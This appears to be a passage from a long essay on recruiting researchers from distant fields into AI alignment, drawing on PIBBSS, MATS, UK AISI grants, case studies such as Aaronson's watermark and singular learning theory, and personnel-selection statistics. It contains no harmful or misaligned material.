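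PIBBSS attributes the difference to vocabulary. A philosopher who works on decision theory can talk to a researcher in agent foundations almost at once, because both already use the same concepts. An evolutionary biologist who wants to explain how a neural network learns must first decide what in the network corresponds to a gene, an organism or a generation, and there may be no good answer. This plausibly explains why some skills transferred within a summer and others did not. But progress is also easier to claim in theoretical work than in experiments on real models, which can fail visibly. PIBBSS itself describes the effect of theoretical work on safety as mostly indirect.

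Nora and Dusan (2024) report in *Retrospective* that the 18 fellows of 2023 had on average about three more years of research experience than their predecessors, and that the typical fellow was finishing a doctorate or already a postdoc. The organisers were considerably more excited about this group's results. But they had also introduced three written progress reports, six weeks together in Prague and a public symposium, and these changes may explain the improvement as much as the fellows' experience does.

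One fellow spent the summer trying to apply computational neuroscience to interpretability. The fellow concluded that its methods don't transfer directly and that some may not be useful at all, although the geometry of how groups of neurons respond looked promising. Matthew Lutz, who had studied collective behavior in army ants, tested experimentally whether groups of language models could do things that a single, more powerful model couldn't. In both cases, the researcher's old field was a better source of questions than of ready-made techniques.

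PIBBSS has struggled to recruit social scientists from the start. In 2022 it attracted few applicants from law, political theory, institutional economics or sociology, and in 2023 most projects were again about natural systems. Nora and Dusan say they had more success with people in neuroscience, dynamical systems, natural philosophy and evolutionary theory. The shortage is therefore better evidence of whom the organisers could reach than of how useful social scientists would be.

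Gabriel Weil, an assistant professor of law, came to alignment from law and worked out how courts could make AI developers pay for the risks they create, including through punitive damages for risks too large to insure. He needed little retraining because liability for dangerous activities was already a legal subject. His project was about governance, so we can learn little from it about whether lawyers can do technical alignment research.

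By 2024 the fellowship had moved to London, and its twelve participants, one of them a journalist, were even more senior than before. PIBBSS reports that six of the eight mentors who rated their project's outcome gave it at least 7 out of 10. One mentor described a fellow's work as "a 70th percentile paper in mech interp" (mechanistic interpretability). That is very respectable for a newcomer's summer project, though it describes a solid paper rather than a transformative idea.

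More of the 2024 projects also dealt with current machine-learning systems, and the organisers thought the projects were less varied than usual. The later groups may therefore have done better partly because PIBBSS chose people and projects closer to mainstream alignment. If so, the improvement would suggest that experience in adjacent fields helps. PIBBSS, now called Principles of Intelligence, has also begun supporting people for longer, hosting full-time research affiliates since January 2024.

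### Ability and motivation in France

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who founded the ML4Good bootcamps and directs CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, recruited olympiad medallists, but few of them stayed. He also sought out students from the École normale supérieure in Paris (ENS Ulm), one of the most selective schools in France. Around 2022 he organised the Von Neumann Symposium on corrigibility, the problem of building an AI system that lets people correct it or switch it off. He found that the motivated people who lasted also reasoned carefully and were willing to publish their work online.

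Segerie gave no figures for the symposium, but some exist for his other activities at the time. Dana, Segerie and Berthet report in *Introducing EffiSciences' AI Safety Unit* that 16 of the 36 people who attended two ten-day bootcamps became highly involved in AI safety. They also taught a course at three elite institutions, including ENS Ulm. Five of its 40 students went on to look for further training, and two planned to teach the course the following year.

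That large gap fits Segerie's view that motivation matters more than raw ability. But people who give up ten days for an intensive bootcamp have already shown interest, while some of the students may just have wanted the credits. Dana and colleagues also note that many top students wanted internships in France and couldn't find any in AI safety, and losing talented people for that reason doesn't show that talent is unimportant.

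Nearly everyone Segerie sought out was exceptionally able, so differences in ability among them could hardly have predicted much. He and his colleagues still considered ability important. In 2023 they advised field-builders to concentrate on a very small number of people, often recognisable in advance as exceptionally bright, exceptionally motivated, or both.

His evidence is also about students. Someone who won a medal at eighteen may never have chosen a research problem or spent a year on one that didn't work. An associate of Segerie's, discussing Wentworth's call to recruit physicists, acknowledged that their organisations had never tried to recruit doctoral students. The symposium is a reasonable warning against choosing people for intelligence alone, but it has very little bearing on whether a physicist with ten years of research experience would do well.

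### Grants for people who stay where they are

The Alignment Project's grants let academics keep their university posts. Its first round drew applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. The fund totalled £27 million, or an average of about £450,000 for each of the 60 projects.

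The table below lists some of the projects by field. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E Faculty Among AI Alignment Project Awardees* describes the grants to statisticians and engineers, and Toulouse School of Economics' *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (2026) describes one of the two grants to economists.

| Field | Researchers | Subject of the project |
|---|---|---|
| Economics | Dirk Bergemann, Stephen Morris and colleagues | Rules and incentives for AI systems, and the effects of what a system remembers or forgets |
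| Economics | Alex Smolin and Piotr Dworczak | How to design interactions between people and AI systems that may be misaligned |
| Physics | Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli | Making the outcome of training more predictable |
| Statistics and engineering | John Duchi, Ben Van Roy and Ramesh Johari | What data an AI system needs to reflect people's honest preferences |
| Engineering | Ben Van Roy | A mathematical model of how training could produce a dangerously misaligned system |

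The physicists' project shows how a method can transfer between fields. Ordinary training behaves like a ball rolling downhill with friction, which loses energy and settles in some hollow, and nobody can predict which one. Silverstein, a string theorist and cosmologist, and G. Bruno De Luca developed a method that behaves like a ball with no friction. It keeps its energy and keeps exploring, and physicists can calculate how much time it should spend in each region. Silverstein and Ganguli plan to test whether this lets people steer a real model towards better-aligned solutions. They already know the mathematics but have to learn about language models.

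The fund announced these grants in February 2026, and a project of this size usually takes years, so it is too early to judge how well the outsiders have done. The grants do show that well-known economists and physicists will work on alignment if someone pays for the research and they can keep their posts. Not every recipient is an outsider, since one grant went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning.

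A second round would have given outsiders another way into alignment and funders more cases to learn from. UK AISI at first expected to reopen applications in summer 2026, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* later said that a similar programme was unlikely that year. Funders could still learn a good deal from the first round. UK AISI shortlisted 101 proposals and funded 60, leaving about 41 teams that came close. If it followed these teams as well as the funded ones, it could see how many would have worked on alignment without the money, much as the American cancer prevention fellowship did with its rejected finalists.

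### A complexity theorist at OpenAI

Scott Aaronson is probably the best-known researcher to have tried alignment after a career in another field. He is a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin who had worked mainly on the powers and limits of quantum computers. In 2022 he took leave to work on safety at OpenAI, where he stayed for two years. His main project was a watermark, a hidden statistical signal that reveals whether a language model wrote a piece of text.

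A language model gives every possible next word a probability, then normally picks one at random in line with those probabilities. Aaronson made the choice depend on a secret key instead. From the key and the last few words, the program calculates a number *r* between 0 and 1 for each candidate. If *p* is the candidate's probability, the model picks the word with the highest value of

*r*^(1/*p*).

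Without the key, the values of *r* look random, and each word still appears as often as it would without the watermark. But the words the model picks tend to have a high *r*. In human-written text, *r* averages 0.5. In watermarked text, it averages 1/(1 + *p*) for a word of probability *p*, which is 0.83 when *p* is 0.2 and close to 0.5 when the word was almost certain. Someone with the key can usually detect the difference from a few hundred words.

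Aaronson already knew the central tool from cryptography, which has long used secret keys to produce numbers that look random. An OpenAI engineer, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, built a working prototype. Aaronson described it in a public lecture in November 2022, about five months after he joined, so this part of his skill transferred quickly.

In the same lecture, Aaronson acknowledged two problems he had not solved. Anyone could remove the watermark by having another AI system paraphrase the text. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, also kept asking him for a mathematical definition of what it would mean for an AI system to love humanity. Aaronson said he would keep thinking about it, but that it was hard to make progress on such enormous questions.

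The *Wall Street Journal* reported in August 2024 that OpenAI had had a watermarking tool ready for about a year but hadn't released it, partly because it feared losing users. Google did put a watermark into its Gemini models. When its researchers published their method in *Nature* that October, they compared it with Aaronson's, among others. His work is therefore well regarded among people who study watermarks.

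Segerie thinks none of this did much for AI safety. He argues that Aaronson applied techniques he already knew to a question that happened to suit them. Segerie also considers Aaronson one of the most promising people anyone could have recruited from outside the field, so he takes the result as evidence against recruiting more outsiders, though he admits that it is a single case.

Aaronson's description of the watermark is fair. A watermark helps people trace what a model wrote, but it doesn't make the model more likely to do what they want. Still, he had a prototype within months because he chose a narrow question. His experience resembles that of the InnoCentive prizewinners, who did well on problems with clear criteria for success. Nobody at OpenAI could give him a version of Sutskever's question with such criteria, and he couldn't produce one himself in two years. This is some evidence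 against the idea that a brilliant theorist will find the right problem unaided, though insiders hadn't found it either. Aaronson has since started a group in Texas that applies theoretical computer science to alignment, so he evidently doesn't consider the attempt finished.

### Physicists who looked for beliefs in language models

Paul Riechers, a theoretical physicist, and Adam Shai, a neuroscientist, used computational mechanics, a theory from physics, to predict what a neural network should contain before they looked inside it. The theory describes what an observer must track to predict a process as well as possible.

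Suppose a machine has two coins, a fair one and one that lands heads 90 percent of the time, and occasionally switches between them out of sight. An observer who starts out thinking the coins are equally likely and sees a head should become about 64 percent confident that the machine tossed the biased coin (0.45 divided by 0.70). Each further toss changes that figure. To predict well, the observer has to track these beliefs about the hidden coin as well as the tosses.

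With three hidden states instead of two, every possible belief is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty. For some simple processes, the beliefs that an ideal observer passes through form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. In 2024 Shai, Riechers and colleagues trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, only to predict the next symbol from such a process. They used a simple linear fit to find the fractal in the network's internal activity, which showed that the network also contained a map of beliefs about the hidden process.

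Riechers changed very little about the mathematics he had learned as a doctoral student, but he applied it to a new object, and the group had help with that. For part of the project, Shai was a PIBBSS affiliate and Riechers was a MATS fellow. One co-author was Gietelink Oldenziel, the former Refine participant. They had their main result within about a year of receiving a first grant for the work, and soon founded a research organisation, Simplex, to continue it.

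The paper appeared at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, and Irving cited this line of work in his 2025 talk. But its most striking results come from small networks trained on artificial processes, where the researchers know the hidden states because they built the processes. Nobody knows the full set of hidden states for ordinary English. Until researchers can apply the theory without knowing them, it will be much more useful for explaining how networks represent things than for finding, for example, a plan to deceive.

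Riechers's work is a better precedent for recruiting physicists than a famous physicist's would be, because we can see exactly what transferred. Riechers had a theory about prediction, and language models are trained to predict. A physicist who specialized in magnets or lasers would not have had that match, however capable she was in general.

### Geometry and the stages of learning

Singular learning theory took longer to reach alignment, and more people were involved. Sumio Watanabe developed it in Japan as a branch of statistics, using algebraic geometry, the study of the shapes that equations define. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne with a background in algebraic geometry, began applying the theory to neural networks with the statistician Susan Wei and others, and they published a first paper in 2020. In 2023 he founded Timaeus with Jesse Hoogland, Gietelink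 Oldenziel and Stan van Wingerden to use the theory for alignment.

A network with only two adjustable numbers, *a* and *b*, each between −1 and 1, shows why geometry matters. If its error is *a*² + *b*², the error is below 0.0001 only in a small disc around zero, which covers about 0.008 percent of the possible settings. If the error is (*ab*)² instead, it is zero whenever either number is zero. The zero-error settings then form a cross, and 5.6 percent of all settings have an error below 0.0001. Real networks have many such crossings.

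Watanabe's theory sums up the local shape in a number λ, the learning coefficient, which is smaller when good settings take up more room. After *n* training examples, an ideal learner prefers the kind of solution with the lowest value of

*nL* + λ log *n*,

where *L* is the average error on each example. Suppose a simple solution has an error of 0.10 and a λ of 2, while a more complicated one has an error of 0.09 and a λ of 10. With 1,000 examples the simple solution scores about 114 and the complicated one 159, so the learner prefers the simple one. With 10,000 examples the scores are about 1,018 and 992, and the preference has switched. The theory therefore predicts that learning can proceed in sudden stages.

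Edmund Lau and others in Melbourne worked out how to estimate λ in real networks. In 2024, Hoogland, Murfet and colleagues used such estimates to divide the training of a small language model into stages, several of which matched changes in what the model could do. This was about four years after that first paper, which is closer to Crick's six years in biology than to the length of a fellowship, even though Murfet had much of the mathematics when he started.

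Later arrivals needed less time because others had already defined the problem. Physicists who took Delbrück's phage course had the same advantage over Delbrück. Yevgeny Liokumovich, an assistant professor of mathematics at the University of Toronto, joined the 2024 PIBBSS fellowship and derived further terms of the formula above in a summer. PIBBSS thinks he might never have moved into alignment without the fellowship.

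Researchers still disagree about how much the theory explains. It describes an ideal learner that weighs every possible setting of a network's numbers, whereas companies train networks by adjusting those numbers a little at a time. Guillaume Corlouer compared the two in very simple models as a PIBBSS fellow in 2023. Nora and Dusan report that the theory's predictions held when training escaped from an ordinary region into a singular one, where the shape has creases or crossings, but seemed to fail when training got stuck in a singular region. Joar Skalse, an alignment researcher, argued the same year that the theory doesn't explain why networks do well on new examples, because it assumes that the solutions with the most room are also the sensible ones.

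By 2025 the Timaeus group and its collaborators had extended some of their methods from toy examples to language models with billions of parameters. They ultimately hope to tell from a model's internal geometry whether training has given it the aims its makers intended. The mathematics clearly transferred, but good results about the stages of training can't establish whether it will make AI systems safer.

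### A biomedical researcher in interpretability

Matthew Clarke built computer models of cancer as a biomedical researcher before he joined the 2024 PIBBSS fellowship and began working on sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, each of which ideally has a single meaning, such as "a day of the week". Researchers often interpret these features one at a time, as though they were independent.

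Clarke counted which features were active together and found a heavy-tailed pattern, in which certain combinations occur far more often than they would if the features were independent. Some features may therefore make sense only when considered together. He worked with Joseph Bloom, an interpretability researcher who already knew the tools well. They and a colleague published the results in December 2024, about six months after the fellowship began.

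PIBBSS credits Clarke with bringing methodological rigour from his old field. That is hard to verify from one project, but a biologist would naturally think of the question he asked, because genes seldom act alone either. Clarke's move is the closest of those described here to what Schunn and Anderson saw in their experiment, where psychologists from other specialisms designed sound tests of an unfamiliar subject. Bloom could give Clarke the practical knowledge that those psychologists lacked.

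Opinion on sparse autoencoders has since become more divided. In March 2025 an interpretability team at Google DeepMind reported that sparse autoencoders had done worse than a simpler method at detecting harmful requests, and the team made work on them a lower priority. Other groups kept developing related tools. This doesn't make Clarke's result wrong, and the result may help explain why single features can mislead. But a newcomer with three months has to work on whatever tools the mentors are using, so much of the project's lasting value depends on the mentors' choice of tools.

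### The people nobody followed

All four of these moves produced something that specialists took seriously, so researchers from distant fields can contribute to alignment. We can't tell from these cases how many do, because people who left without results are as hard to trace here as in the alumni lists of earlier fellowships. PIBBSS lists every project from 2023, including that of a fellow who submitted no written work, but its 2024 report highlights only six of the twelve fellows.

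The success rates are also very uncertain. If 8 of the 20 fellows in 2022 made good progress, the middle of PIBBSS's range, the true rate for such people could be anywhere from about 19 to 64 percent because the sample is so small. The organisers and mentors also decided what counted as good progress. Both had given up months for the fellowship, and the organisers were applying for money to run it again. Shimi had similar reasons to be generous and still gave himself a zero, so self-assessment isn't always flattering. But he had written down a demanding aim before he started, while "interesting progress" is vague enough to describe most outcomes.

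A programme deciding whether to take more outsiders would also need to know how well the people it could have admitted instead would have done. Nobody, including PIBBSS, has compared PIBBSS fellows with such a group, for example the best machine-learning engineers whom other programmes rejected that summer.

Mentors come closest to making that comparison, because many of them also supervise people with conventional backgrounds. Of the ten who answered a survey in 2022, six said the fellowship was a better use of their time than what they would otherwise have done, and two said it was about as good. Most of those surveyed in 2024 also found it more useful than their typical work. This is mildly encouraging, since senior people's time is the field's scarcest resource. But mentors who agree to supervise a philosopher or a biologist probably like the idea already, and four of the 14 mentors in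 2022 didn't answer.

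## What predicts how well a newcomer will do

Programmes usually have to predict how well applicants will do from a written application, a few tests and an interview. Psychologists have studied the same problem in workplaces for decades and find that people with more previous experience do hardly any better in a new job than people with less, even when the experience is relevant. If this held for alignment too, programmes would have little reason to prefer an applicant from machine learning to one from physics. But most of this research covers ordinary jobs, and nobody has yet used the fullest selection data from an alignment fellowship to compare admitted fellows from near and distant fields.

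### Experience, tests and interviews

Van Iddekinge, Arnold and colleagues (2019) combined 81 samples of workers in *A meta-analysis of the criterion-related validity of prehire work experience* and found a correlation of 0.06 between earlier experience and job performance. At that correlation, about 52 of every 100 people in the more experienced half of a workforce would also be in the better-performing half, compared with about 50 if experience made no difference. Counting only experience relevant to the current job raised the correlation to just 0.07.

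Experience mattered somewhat more when people had just started a job, and experience with particular tasks predicted how well they did in training, though few studies looked at either. Both exceptions are important for a three-month fellowship, where everyone has just started and most people are still learning. We would also expect both if relevant experience gives people a head start that others later make up.

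The workers in these studies probably differed less than a physicist and a machine-learning engineer do, because an employer had judged all of them fit for the job. Comparing them can't show how someone from an unrelated field would do. So a correlation of 0.07 is a good reason not to give much weight to how many years an applicant has worked in machine learning, but a weaker reason to ignore whether she has worked in it at all.

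Other ways of choosing people work better. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares its revised estimates with those in a well-known 1998 summary. The table's last column converts each revised correlation into the same terms as before, assuming that scores and performance both follow a bell curve.

| Way of choosing | 1998 correlation with performance | Revised correlation | Of 100 people in the top half on this measure, number in the top half for performance |
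|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview (same questions for everyone) | 0.51 | 0.42 | 64 |
| Test of job knowledge | 0.48 | 0.40 | 63 |
| Sample of the work itself | 0.54 | 0.33 | 61 |
| Test of general mental ability | 0.51 | 0.31 | 60 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 56 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | 52 |

Even the best method makes many mistakes, but small advantages in prediction make a larger difference when a programme is very selective. If it admitted the 5 percent of applicants who scored highest on a structured interview with a correlation of 0.42 with performance, the average person admitted would perform at about the 81st percentile of all applicants. If it admitted the 5 percent with the most experience, the figure would be about the 56th. Results also vary a lot between workplaces, and in about one in ten the correlation for structured interviews is probably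 below 0.18.

Some psychologists think Sackett and colleagues lowered the estimates too far, especially the one for mental ability, which a later update puts at only 0.23. But years of experience rank near the bottom of either list.

The methods near the top mostly test the job itself rather than general qualities, which is a problem for researchers from distant fields. Sackett and colleagues point out that tests of job knowledge and samples of work make little sense when people will learn the job after they start. A chemist who has never trained a model will fail a test of model training, however quickly she might have learned. A programme could instead give applicants a short text on an unfamiliar problem and some data, then ask them to design the next experiment. That would come closer to measuring preparation for future learning, which Bransford and Schwartz thought most tests of transfer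 had missed.

### Stars who change employers

Outstanding performance also depends on where a person works. In *Can They Take it With Them?*, Groysberg and Nanda followed research analysts at investment banks from 1988 to 1996. When star analysts changed employers, their performance fell immediately and stayed lower for at least five years. Those who moved alone or to a weaker firm declined most. In the published version (2008), analysts who moved between equally capable firms did worse for only two years, and those who moved to a more capable firm or brought teammates along had no significant decline.

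Some decline is likely after any exceptional period, because part of the success was luck. But that decline should affect every kind of mover, so it doesn't easily explain why those who kept their colleagues did better. The groups may have differed in other ways, since a strong firm can choose which stars it hires.

These analysts changed firms but not occupations. A neuroscientist who moves into alignment changes subject and also leaves behind her laboratory, technicians and collaborators. Some of the pivot penalty may therefore come from losing them rather than from knowing less about the new field. For the same reason, an excellent record from an excellent group is weaker evidence of one member's ability than it looks. A selector could ask what the applicant did personally, and a programme could sometimes admit two people who already work well together.

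### How MATS scored distance

The most detailed public data on selection for alignment research come from an unsigned website that analyses MATS's records (MATS, 2026). The analysis, dated 10 May 2026, covers applications, mentors' ratings and later publications. A note in MATS's *10.0 process & design questions* mentions that someone called Sanyu noticed an error in the application form, and MATS's staff profile *Sanyu Rajakumar* describes the man who runs its application process. The analysis therefore probably came from someone at MATS or someone MATS gave the data to, but its conclusions may not be MATS's official view.

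It reads like a working document, and some of its numbers are inconsistent. The number of fellows used in one calculation is 57 on one page and 37 on another. References to a "project memory" and automated checks suggest that an AI agent did much of the work. The raw counts seem reliable enough, and they are consistent with MATS's public statement that it selects about 4 to 7 percent of applicants.

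For the summer 2026 cohort, 2,203 people applied. A language model screened out those who clearly fell short, then graded the rest against written criteria. About 600 reached the last stage, where mentors reviewed them and ranked the 189 they wanted. In the end, 126 people received offers.

MATS scored applicants for experimental work 50 percent on research skill, 35 percent on technical execution and 15 percent on soft skills. The technical execution score was 50 percent machine-learning engineering, 30 percent software engineering and 20 percent mathematics. Before adding up the total, MATS multiplied the research score by 1.0 if an applicant's experience directly matched the projects they had applied for, by 0.85 if it was adjacent, and by 0.60 if it was distant.

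Distance from the field can lower an applicant's total twice. Suppose a physicist and an alignment researcher both score 8 out of 10 for research skill. The alignment researcher keeps all 8 points. The physicist, if her experience counts as distant, keeps 4.8, which is less than someone with direct experience would get for a mediocre 5. Research skill is half the total, so the multiplier lowers her total by 1.6 points. She will probably also score lower on machine-learning engineering. If she gets 2 there and the alignment researcher gets 7, she falls almost another 0.9 points behind.

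MATS's *Are the composite weights right?* describes the three multipliers as "essentially optimal", but the test behind this was narrow. It compared how well different multipliers predicted which applicants mentors would rank, using 480 applicants for experimental work who had reached the last stage, 65 of whom were ranked. No combination did noticeably better than the existing one. But the values tried for distant experience ranged only from 0.4 to 0.7, which left out a mild discount or none at all. All 480 applicants had also come through a process that used the existing multipliers. Most importantly, the test measured agreement with mentors' choices. If mentors undervalue physicists, a score that also undervalues them will predict those choices very well.

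Surprisingly, the same calculation showed that once the other scores were known, a higher score for machine-learning engineering didn't make mentors any more likely to rank an applicant, whereas mathematics mattered about three times as much as its weight in the total. This is mildly encouraging for mathematicians and physicists. But the scores overlap, so some of the effect attributed to mathematics or software engineering may be due to machine-learning skill. Mentors in interpretability put a lot of weight on mathematics, while those working on control and oversight cared more about software engineering and soft skills.

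### What programmes tell applicants

In January 2026, MATS told applicants for this same cohort that machine-learning experience was "helpful but not required" and that many successful fellows came from fields such as mathematics and physics. In its call for the cohort starting in January 2027 (MATS), it welcomes technical researchers without such experience if they can show strong reasoning and research potential. These statements are compatible with the scoring, which marks such applicants down but doesn't exclude them. Still, a physicist could easily take "not required" to mean that her lack of experience would matter little, when it could lower her score by a quarter or more.

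MATS's *How to get into MATS* gives a more realistic impression. It describes the strongest candidates as having a record of research or competence relevant to their chosen projects, and it recommends practicing machine-learning and software engineering.

Other organisations' statements are hard to compare with these. The Astra Fellowship requires no earlier experience in AI safety, but applicants without it may still have years of experience training models. The employers MATS Research interviewed in late 2025 mostly wanted people who need little supervision, which rules out many newcomers to machine learning even though the employers didn't list experience in it as a requirement. Rogers-Smith reported in 2022 that Anthropic thought it could teach machine learning to good engineers, but this may no longer describe how AI companies hire.

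### When a useful test shows no correlation

Applicants to three earlier MATS cohorts took a commercial coding test called CodeSignal. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* found that accepted applicants had outscored rejected ones in 70 to 78 percent of random pairings. But among those admitted, the correlations between test scores and mentors' later ratings were −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02. The analysis treats this as strong evidence that MATS should drop the test or give it less weight.

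That conclusion is too confident because of range restriction, the weakening of a correlation that occurs when we observe only people who already scored well. Suppose eight people apply to a programme and score from 1 to 8 on a test. If the programme admitted them all, mentors would give them these ratings:

| Test score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentor's rating | 2 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 7 |

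Across all eight people, the correlation is 0.93, so the test predicts ratings very well. But the programme admits only the top three, whose ratings are 7, 8 and 7, and among them the correlation is zero. Someone who saw only these three might scrap the test, although it had kept out five people who would have done worse.

With realistic numbers the effect is smaller but still large. If *r* is the correlation among all applicants and *u* is the spread of scores among those admitted, as a fraction of the spread among all applicants, the correlation among those admitted is

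*ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²).

When a programme admits the top 5 percent on a test, *u* is 0.37, and a correlation of 0.50 among all applicants falls to about 0.21 among those admitted. The 0.50 is higher than any of the revised figures in the table of hiring methods.

MATS didn't admit people on the coding test alone, so the spread of scores narrowed much less than it would have if it had. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) calculates that if a test has a correlation of 0.5 with the measure selectors actually use, and they admit 10 percent of applicants, the spread of test scores among those admitted is still 89 percent of the spread among all applicants. The paper's revised estimates are lower than the 1998 ones largely because earlier researchers had assumed far more narrowing than this.

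But selecting on several qualities at once can hide a test's value in another way. Applicants with mediocre coding scores got into MATS only if they were impressive in some other way, while excellent coders could be weaker elsewhere. Among the people admitted, the two advantages partly cancel out. There is some sign of this in the first two cohorts, where fellows with higher coding scores got clearly lower ratings for mission alignment, meaning commitment to reducing the risks from AI, and may have been admitted with less of it because they coded well.

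Selection can hide much of the coding test's correlation with later performance. Suppose the test has a correlation of 0.5 with the selectors' overall judgement, that judgement has a correlation of 0.4 with later performance, and 10 percent of applicants get in. By the standard formula, a correlation of 0.20 between the test and performance among all applicants would fall to 0.04 among those admitted, and a correlation of 0.40 would fall to 0.28. Pooling the three MATS cohorts gives a correlation of about −0.09, with a 95 percent interval from roughly −0.23 to 0.05. This is good evidence that the coding test was not a strong predictor, but it could still have been modestly useful, especially for ruling out people who can't program.

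MATS seems to have kept some kind of coding test, since it says that applicants for experimental work in the January 2027 cohort could face a coding assessment of three to five hours, along with a test of research taste. A test of taste is promising for researchers from distant fields because it doesn't depend on their record. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* found that, in the summer 2026 data, such a test predicted mentors' choices about as well as the total score did. It's too early to know whether a test of taste also predicts good research.

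### How much an application can predict

MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* used everything scored in the applications to predict mentors' ratings of fellows in three cohorts. The scores covered education, the coding test and, in the later two cohorts, reviewers' ratings of publications and independence, among other things. Together they explained 8, 34 and 26 percent of the variation in mentors' ratings in the three cohorts. In the first cohort, predicting each fellow's rating from the application would make the squared errors only 8 percent smaller than predicting the average rating for everyone.

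Even these figures are partly luck, because each calculation used only 55 to 67 fellows. Five meaningless features would explain about 9 percent of the variation among 57 people by chance, so the 8 percent is no evidence of prediction. The later calculations may have used as many as nine features, which could explain about 15 percent by chance. But the figures cover only people who were good enough to get in, so applications would probably predict more among all applicants. The score seems to identify very weak candidates, since mentors almost never ranked people near the bottom of those who reached the last stage.

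The score also did not predict how well 87 applicants did on a work test that Anthropic designed. The correlation was 0.05, with an interval from −0.17 to 0.26. These applicants, too, had already passed several rounds of selection.

According to the analysis, an applicant's publication record is the most consistent signal, because it went with both better mentor ratings and more publications after the fellowship. This finding is weaker than it sounds. MATS scored publication records in only two of the three cohorts with enough ratings data. For later publications, MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* covered 21 fellows from one of these cohorts and 87 from the other, of whom only 13 had published by then. It's also unsurprising that people who have published before go on to publish again.

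The analysis doesn't separate papers in physics from papers in machine learning, so we can't tell from it whether a physicist's twenty papers predict good work in alignment as well as twenty machine learning papers would. Schunn and Anderson's experiment, in which experienced psychologists used sound methods on an unfamiliar subject, suggests that a record in another field should have some predictive value.

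Applicants with a referee from inside the field were much more likely to succeed. MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* found that mentors ranked 19.6 percent of applicants who had a referee at an AI safety organisation and 7.2 percent of those who didn't. They ranked 9.7 percent of applicants who had a referee in a science or engineering subject outside AI and 8.3 percent of those who didn't. Some of the gap for safety referees arises because applicants who have them tend to have already done safety research. But a letter from, say, a physics professor evidently did little for an applicant, which fits what employers told MATS Research about academic references.

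### What mentors' ratings measure

Mentors rated fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and mission alignment, and the overall rating is the average of the four. Half of it therefore depends on knowledge and commitment that people already in the field have had more time to develop. Suppose a physicist gets 8 for domain skill, 8 for execution, 5 for knowledge and 7 for mission alignment, while an insider gets 7, 7, 8 and 8. The insider's overall rating is 7.5 and the physicist's is 7.0, although the physicist scored higher on both domain skill and execution.

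Using only the ratings for research might not solve this. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that a single factor accounts for 60 to 69 percent of the variation across the four ratings. The analysis calls this a halo effect, in which a mentor's general impression of someone influences every rating. If so, a fellow who doesn't know the field's vocabulary may get a lower rating for research too. The ratings might also be correlated because a capable fellow will probably both do good research and learn quickly about AI safety.

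Mentors have other reasons to favour familiar work without meaning to. They chose the fellows and often the projects, they find it easier to judge methods they use themselves, and they rate fellows after about three months, which is early for someone who spent the first two learning how language models work. A mentor impressed by an unusual background could instead rate a fellow too highly, as may have happened in PIBBSS, whose mentors had volunteered to work with outsiders. MATS also has reviewers assess fellows' research plans, and their assessments agreed only weakly with the mentors' ratings. Either at least one of the two is a poor measure of how good a fellow is, or they measure quite different things.

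### Fellows from distant fields with the same score

None of these results show whether admitted applicants from distant fields do better or worse than other fellows with the same total score. That comparison would be the most direct test of the discount. If they consistently did better, MATS would be marking them down too much, and if they did worse, it would be marking them down too little.

MATS could not make the comparison for the summer cohort in May 2026 because the cohort had only just begun. It could do so now, but one cohort is small. If 20 of the 126 people with offers came from distant fields, their average performance would have to differ from the others' by about half a standard deviation to stand out from chance, roughly the gap between the 50th and the 68th percentile. MATS could also score the old applications of the 275 fellows from the three earlier cohorts whose ratings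 it has. If the same share of them came from distant fields, it could detect a difference of about a third of a standard deviation.

The comparison could mislead, because mentors may have demanded more from a physicist than from an engineer with the same score. The physicists who got in could then be unusually good in ways the score doesn't measure, and they would do better on average even if the discount were about right for physicists in general. Looking mainly at people who barely got in would help, because they are the ones a slightly different discount would affect.

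MATS would also need a better measure of success than mentors' ratings. It already has part of one in the double-blind review of fellows' work that it uses to help decide who can stay for another 6 to 12 months. About three-quarters of fellows stay. If reviewers who don't know the fellows' backgrounds judged their work again at the end of that extension, newcomers would have had up to 15 months to catch up.

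## How much weight to give adjacent experience

A programme that ranks applicants has to decide how much weight to give adjacent experience before better data is available. Simple arithmetic shows that this weight depends on the programme's estimates of how long a newcomer will take to learn, how good she will be afterwards, and how many years her work will be useful.

### A break-even model

Suppose a recruit contributes nothing during ramp-up and then works at a steady rate. If *T* is the useful time left, *r* is her ramp-up time and *s* is her strength once trained, she contributes

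(*T* − *r*) × *s*.

A researcher's useful time might end when she retires or changes jobs, when AI systems learn to do the work, or when companies build the systems the research aimed to make safe.

A machine-learning engineer who joins a team running experiments on language models might have a ramp-up of half a year and a strength of 1. A physicist who joins the same team might need a year and a half, then reach a strength of 1.5. These inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. The two break even when

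*T* − 0.5 = 1.5 × (*T* − 1.5),

which gives *T* = 3.5 years.

| Useful time | Engineer | Physicist | Physicist, if no stronger than the engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 years | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 3.5 years | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 years | 4.5 | 5.25 | 3.5 |
| 10 years | 9.5 | 12.75 | 8.5 |

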